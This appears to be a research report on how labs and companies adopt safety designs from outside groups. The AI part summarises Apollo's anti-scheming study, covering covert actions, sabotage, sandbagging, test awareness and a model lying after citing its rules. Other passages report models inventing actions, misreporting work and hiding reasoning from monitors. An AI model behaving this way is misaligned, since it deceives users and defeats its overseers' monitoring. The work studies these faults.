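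The researchers wrote a short set of rules that began by banning covert actions and deception. If a model could not follow the rules, it was supposed to refuse and tell someone. The training then went as follows:

1. The model attempted tasks with the rules in front of it. Many were impossible to finish without secretly breaking an instruction.
2. The researchers selected attempts in which the model acted honestly and cited the rules in its reasoning.
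3. They trained the model on those attempts but left out the rules, so that it would learn to apply them from memory.
4. They gave the model more practice and rewarded it only for its actions. Rewarding its reasoning as well might have taught it to hide what it was thinking.

A model could do well on the impossible tasks by refusing everything. The training therefore included very similar tasks that the model could complete honestly, to teach it to tell the two apart.

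The final tests covered a wider range of behaviour than the training, including sabotage and deliberately poor work. There were 26 of them, with more than 180 scenarios, and different researchers had built them independently of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

| Measure | Model | Before training | After training |
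|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions a test | o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning that mentions a test | o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times less common. The counts include only cases where the model's reasoning clearly showed that it meant to deceive, and Hobbhahn estimated that a looser definition would roughly double the counts. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules, or cited them and lied anyway. Very occasionally, a model made up a rule requiring it to lie.

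### Honesty or recognition of a test

The drop could mean the models became more honest, or that they learned to behave well when they suspected a test. The table gives some reason for concern, since both models mentioned tests more often after the training.

To check whether these suspicions affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task and let it continue. The rate of covert actions rose when they removed thoughts about being tested and fell from 24% to 18% when they added such thoughts. Awareness of tests therefore probably explains some of the improvement. Hobbhahn told Wiblin that he thought it accounted for a minority of cases.

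Another result suggests that the thirtyfold drop overstates the benefit in ordinary use. In a separate OpenAI test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't, training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI measured them differently, and it did not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. Still, cutting deception by about half would be valuable to users.

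Apollo also tested a harder case by first training o4-mini to secretly sabotage an imaginary successor. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed this goal, but Apollo still found situations in which the model acted on it. The researchers did not teach the model to resist the anti-scheming training, which a more capable scheming model might try to do.

Apollo concluded that the method was not sufficient for future models, which is a fair reading of its evidence. The study is good evidence that training can change how these two models behave in unfamiliar tests, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a model that knows how its developers test for deception.

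### Fitting the method into a lab's training

Later stages of a model's training can undo some of what earlier stages achieved. After the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini further in skills such as coding, using over 100 times as much computing power. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before the anti-scheming training. It cited the rules in about 66% of cases, down from 82%, and began to treat them more like suggestions.

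A lab that adopted the method would therefore have to keep checking it as the rest of the training changed. An outside group can't do that without knowing what the other training stages involve. Even after working with OpenAI for months, Hobbhahn said he did not know how leading labs check the tasks they use for training. He suspected that many of these tasks accidentally reward cheating, but he had no inside information.

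Apollo has since argued that outsiders should assess training runs as a standard part of AI safety. They could then look for problems before the usual tests of a finished model. Labs would also have to share information about some of their most closely guarded work.

### Use in released models

The study does not show that OpenAI used the anti-scheming training in a product. When OpenAI announced the results, it said it had trained GPT-5 to admit its limits and ask for clarification, but did not say that this training used the method it had tested with Apollo.

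OpenAI's later models have some similar training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses many examples to teach the model the company's written principles, and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in tests designed to provoke this. But OpenAI was using deliberative alignment before Apollo helped test it against scheming, so the similarity does not show that Apollo's tasks or findings shaped Astra. Better evidence would be a statement from OpenAI that it had used those tasks, or the study's rules, to train a released model.

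The documented result counts as research use on this comparison's scale of adoption. The collaboration was unusually close because an outside group helped change versions of OpenAI's commercial models, but OpenAI kept control of the models and of what happened next.

The study's tests have been used more widely than its training. OpenAI included them in a pilot in which labs evaluated one another's models. Apollo Research also continued to test OpenAI's models around the time of release, and its *Scheming research* lists assessments from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo has also assessed models from Anthropic and Meta. Its release testing is regular at OpenAI, which can arrange it without changing how it trains a model.

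Labs sometimes adopt training methods from outside. Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation in 2023, and Meta used it to train the Llama 3 models it released the next year. The method trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. It was simpler than the usual approach, which needs a separate model to score answers, and Meta could see whether it gave better results.

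That example shows that a lab can adopt a method invented elsewhere, but this method has general uses and did not come from a safety group. The technique in the Apollo study was OpenAI's, so it isn't a second example. Results are also less likely to persuade a lab to adopt training against deception. Customers would welcome fewer false reports of finished work, but the lab can't easily tell whether a model has become honest or better at hiding its lies.

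Reading the model's reasoning helped Apollo investigate that question, but this method may become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI concluded that labs need ways to check alignment beyond reading this text. Interpretability tools are an obvious candidate, so labs have a stronger reason to want them than when models' reasoning was easier to trust.

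## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Companies used all nine designs in some form but relied on them to very different degrees. The four grades of adoption describe AI labs, so they fit the five internet cases only loosely.

| Case | Builder | Main adopters | Highest grade of adoption | Protection | Who controls changes | What pushed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | ISRG, a nonprofit | Small websites, hosting companies | Default at many hosts | Kept | ISRG, within the CA/Browser Forum's rules | No price, less work, browser warnings |
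| Signal Protocol | Open Whisper Systems | WhatsApp, Messenger, Google | Default | Kept on WhatsApp, lost on Instagram | Each company, in its own app | WhatsApp's founders |
| The Update Framework | University researchers, Tor developers | Sigstore, car suppliers, Docker | Default in Sigstore | Kept in Sigstore, on its way out at Docker | Each adopter | New systems with little to convert |
| Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control | Privacy researchers, later with browser makers and publishers | Browsers, websites | Legal duty for websites (GPC only) | Mostly ignored (DNT), partly honoured (GPC) | W3C for the signal, states for its legal effect | California law |
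| DP-3T | Mostly European academics | Apple, Google, health authorities | Part of both phone systems, but optional for users | Matching stayed on phones | Apple and Google | The pandemic, Bluetooth limits |
| Inspect and Petri | AISI, Anthropic | Apollo, METR, AISI, Anthropic | Release testing | Weaker as models recognise tests | AISI, Meridian Labs | Less duplicated work |
| Capability tests | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety, METR | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | Release testing | Labs publish scores but set their own thresholds | Builders for the questions, labs for their use | Low cost, no need to share the model |
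| Safety framework templates | METR | Twelve AI companies | Condition on decisions | Often weakened | Each lab | Anthropic's example, governments |
| Interpretability and alignment training | Apollo, Decode Research, Transluce | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Research use, release testing for Docent | No public evidence that Apollo's training reached a product | The labs | Shared research interests |

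The entry for Docent, the tool for searching records of agents' work, relies on claims by its builder, Transluce. Transluce wrote in its funding request that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that Docent was part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. If so, at least one lab has used an outside group's analysis tool on a model it was about to release, but one release doesn't show that labs do this routinely.

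In most of these cases, the company that adopted the design also gained control over it. Let's Encrypt is the main exception, because ISRG runs the service itself instead of only handing over code.

### Why some technologies spread

In RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba list four factors that are relevant here: a net benefit to each adopter, deployment by one party at a time, free code, and freedom from restrictions. The last means that anyone can build or use the technology without legal or financial obstacles.

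Security flaws did little to slow a protocol's early spread, because attackers often ignored it until many people used it. Freedom to change the design became important later, when people wanted to fix its faults or use it for something new.

Thaler (2017), in RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, stresses that the benefits should exceed the costs for each organisation involved, not just overall. Governments can change that balance with subsidies or penalties, and designers by giving away code or limiting a technology to uses where everyone involved gains.

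Government incentives and mandates don't always work. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, the successor to IPv4, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler found that few of these policies benefited companies enough to increase IPv6 use much, because workarounds kept IPv4 running well enough. Use didn't grow significantly until a few years after several regions had run out of IPv4 addresses. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, also helped by getting competing companies to switch on IPv6 at the same time, so none of them had to fear losing customers to a rival if something broke.

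A change of default did more for Explicit Congestion Notification, which lets routers signal congestion without dropping data. Early attempts to use it had made some home routers crash. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept it by default when another computer requested it. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. This did not yet mean it was widely used, because routers also had to mark the traffic before anyone benefited.

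In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) tested ideas like these on 155 IETF documents that experts had labelled as successful or not. A document was more likely to succeed if it added value to other protocols, or if only the two ends of a connection had to change. It was less likely to if the whole internet might have to change. The sample is small, and the researchers started with 177 possible explanatory features, so some individual results could be due to chance, but the overall pattern agrees with Thaler and Aboba.

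Another result is less encouraging for safety groups, but the evidence for it is weak. *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), which describes its investigation as preliminary, found that extensions targeting security were the most likely to fail among new application and transport protocols. McQuistin and colleagues, using labels from a team that Nikkhah led, found no statistically significant effect of security.

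### Where the factors predict wrongly

Adoption in these cases depended largely on whether the adopter gained on balance and whether it could act alone. A website owner gained from a Let's Encrypt certificate the same day, and Apollo could stop maintaining its own testing software whether or not METR did the same. Advertising companies had little to gain from honouring Do Not Track. A lab can run VCT, the virology test, by itself and at little cost.

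The Signal Protocol did better than the list would suggest. Some of the world's largest technology companies adopted it, even though developers described licence fees, poor documentation and a threatened lawsuit. Restrictions like these can stop a volunteer project, but they may be only a small expense for a large company.

DP-3T also did better than predicted. A contact-tracing app is almost useless to its first user, and the design required two competing phone makers to make changes. Thaler and Aboba would count both as handicaps. Apple and Google overcame the second by acting together, much as the IPv6 companies did, and the pandemic gave them an unusually strong reason to do so.

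The Update Framework did worse at Docker than expected. Docker could add it alone, the code was free, and users who turned it on got more protection immediately, but hardly anyone turned it on. Thaler and Aboba recognise that people may never turn a feature on, but don't list the default setting as a separate factor.

A larger limitation is that these factors predict how widely a design spreads but not whether its protections survive. Safety frameworks score well on all four. METR's example text is free, any lab can publish a framework alone, and a basic one takes little work to write. Labs adopted frameworks quickly but later weakened many of the commitments in them.

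Net benefit is also hard to judge in advance, although once a company has adopted a tool, anyone can say that the benefits must have outweighed the drawbacks. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort advance estimates, and reports that some early advocates damaged IPv6's credibility by exaggerating its advantages. Arkko and Hardie's *Report from the IAB Workshop on Design Expectations vs. Deployment Reality* summarises a 2019 meeting where internet engineers similarly concluded that perceived need drives adoption, and that "expecting people to recognize obvious virtues" is unlikely to work. A safety group should therefore ask what problem a lab's engineers think they have.

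### Four explanations compared

A company might adopt an outside tool because the tool saves it work, because an insider wants it, because a gatekeeper or law requires it, or because adopting it costs no income. Let's Encrypt fits all four explanations. It saved site owners work, had Mozilla engineers among its founders, benefited from browser warnings, and took no income from the sites that used it. Other cases are therefore more useful for telling the explanations apart.

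Inspect is the best evidence that organizations adopt a reference implementation because it saves them work. Apollo and METR both replaced their own working software with it, though no law or customer required them to. Global Privacy Control counts against this explanation, because it gives websites extra work and less data to sell, yet Google's advertising products act on it in states that require them to.

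WhatsApp is the best evidence that insiders matter, since its founders backed the encryption project through about two years of work. Apollo's anti-scheming study is a counterexample. OpenAI's own researchers did most of the training, but there is still no public evidence that the training reached a product. The difference may be authority, because WhatsApp's founders ran the company, while a research team at a large lab usually has to persuade someone else.

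*Ten people on the inside*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how little such a team might be able to do. It imagines a careless lab where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. The ten might get 3% of the company's computing power, and colleagues would undo any measure that made their own work harder. Outsiders could help by designing safeguards that need few resources and little cooperation from other teams.

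A commenter drawing on experience at Google replied that almost every useful safeguard changes someone else's work, and that 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic. The commenter thought checking records of internal AI use after the fact might be manageable. Docent does something similar, which may help explain why labs have tried it.

The contrast between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control is the strongest evidence that legal pressure helps get a standard adopted. Apple had a similar effect on contact tracing when it refused to relax its Bluetooth limits for centralised apps. Companies don't always need such pressure, since WhatsApp encrypted messages without anyone requiring it to.

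Do Not Track also supports the income explanation, because the companies that refused it expected to lose advertising revenue. The Python Package Index (PyPI) counts against it. PyPI is free, so it had no sales to lose by installing The Update Framework, but it had still not finished doing so after 12 years. Organizations are less likely to object to a tool that doesn't threaten their income, but they still need a reason to do the work of installing it.

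In the voluntary cases, organizations usually adopted a protection only when they had a positive reason to and the drawbacks were tolerable. Where a protection threatened the adopter's main source of income, as with web tracking, a law achieved much more than a working design had. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it built weapons filters and later delayed a model, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

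### How AI labs differ from earlier adopters

Let's Encrypt could begin with millions of small websites that commercial certificate authorities served badly, whereas a safety group has only a handful of leading labs to approach. Agreement from one lab can therefore have a large effect, as when WhatsApp's adoption of the Signal Protocol protected more than a billion people. But the group can't build its reputation gradually among thousands of small customers, one refusal leaves a large gap in adoption, and each lab has more bargaining power than a small website.

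Secrecy mostly hurts outside builders, who may have to design tools for systems they have never seen. It also hides some risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research on AI that companies use internally, considers a lab that unknowingly lets a scheming model automate its research. People outside the company might have no released product that would let them notice the problem.

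Labs could share more than they do. *Let's have more partial insiders* points out that outsiders can lack things such as model weights, training data, incident reports, computing power and influence over decisions. A lab can grant some of these without hiring anyone. The essay suggests that outsiders start with a small project, such as taking an experiment that worked on open models and repeating it on a closed one. It advises them to keep criticising labs openly and to be very reluctant to give up the right to publish.

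Outside evaluators sometimes need secrecy too. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts could keep them out of a model's training data. Participants at Google DeepMind thought this approach would be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies.

AI tools also go out of date quickly. A website can renew its certificates with the same protocol for years, but METR already needs harder tasks for the newest models. Outside groups therefore need continuing funding as well as money for the first version. Frequent releases do help them, because each new model gives a lab another chance to add a test while there are few users to disrupt. PyPI, by contrast, had to fit The Update Framework into software that programmers already relied on.

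Perhaps the most damaging difference is that outsiders often can't see when an AI lab's safeguard fails. A browser rejects an expired certificate immediately, and webXray could visit thousands of websites to count their advertising cookies. If a lab runs a capability test badly, readers of its system card may see only a lower, more reassuring score. Early access can help, though the lab still decides who gets it and when. Before OpenAI released o3, Transluce found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users.

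Finally, a safeguard can delay the product. WhatsApp kept running while its engineers added encryption, but a lab that waits for better security may lose its lead to a rival. Labs could reduce this danger by introducing a safeguard together, as companies did with IPv6, although competition law makes some agreements risky. The problem is smaller when a safety tool also improves the product, for example by catching a coding agent's false reports.

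### The case against the strategy

One objection is that labs accept only what they would have built anyway. Apple already had a small contact-tracing team when DP-3T's concerns reached it, and TransformerLens took its core ideas from an internal Anthropic tool. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* says that Petri came out of the company's fellowship programme. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies themselves increasingly do the work of making models safe. On this view, outside groups spend charitable money trying to influence a decision that a rich company has already made.

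Builders can reply that a safeguard's quality and timing also matter, and both mattered at WhatsApp. Anthropic apparently found a use for Docent even though it had its own engineers. This is a good defence of outside work, though better or earlier safeguards are a more modest aim than the original hope of changing what labs decide to do.

The more serious objection is that an outside tool can make a lab look responsible without affecting its decisions. A system card full of respected tests may reassure customers and regulators even if no score would have stopped the release. SpaceXAI's response to Grok 4.6's high VCT score is one example. Transluce acknowledges a milder form of this danger in its own work, where it expects most kinds of failure to look like "being moderately successful but not doing enough to move the needle".

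The builders' best answer is that published results give critics evidence to use. For example, people can question SpaceXAI's thresholds because the company reported the score. Publishing results is better than not publishing them, but it changes a decision only if somebody can make the company respond.

Some sceptics would therefore focus on the organisations that deploy AI. A bank or hospital decides which data and permissions a model receives, and many harms depend on those choices. There are also far more deployers than labs, and they can refuse to buy a product that fails a test. But deployers have less influence over dangers that arise inside a lab before it sells a model, such as theft of the model or a rogue deployment.

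Others would put public pressure on the labs. Animal welfare groups used negotiation and public campaigns to win pledges from food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. But the cost of buying different eggs is limited and fairly predictable, whereas a lab may believe it could lose its market position after even a short delay. A campaign against a lab would probably have to threaten a much larger loss than the egg campaigns did.

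Pressure and tools can also support each other, because campaigners and lawmakers need something specific to demand. Global Privacy Control gave California a signal it could enforce. In Illinois, SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries. MINT reports that AVERI, the group that promotes outside audits, endorsed the bill. Auditors will need ways to check what companies tell them, and outside groups could supply some of these before the deadline.

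The harshest argument is that outside safety work could make a catastrophe more likely. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that cautious labs adopt outside standards and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and move ahead, so the most advanced lab is more likely to be a reckless one. xAI did not take part in METR's study of four companies' internal AI use, which is some evidence of uneven adoption.

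This argument depends on how much a safeguard slows a lab down. Running VCT takes little time, so a rival gains almost nothing by skipping it. A promise to pause can slow a lab much more, and Anthropic eventually limited its own promise. The essay also assumes that the safety movement lacks a strong advocacy and policy branch. Its reasoning therefore supports rules that bind every lab more than it supports abandoning outside tools.
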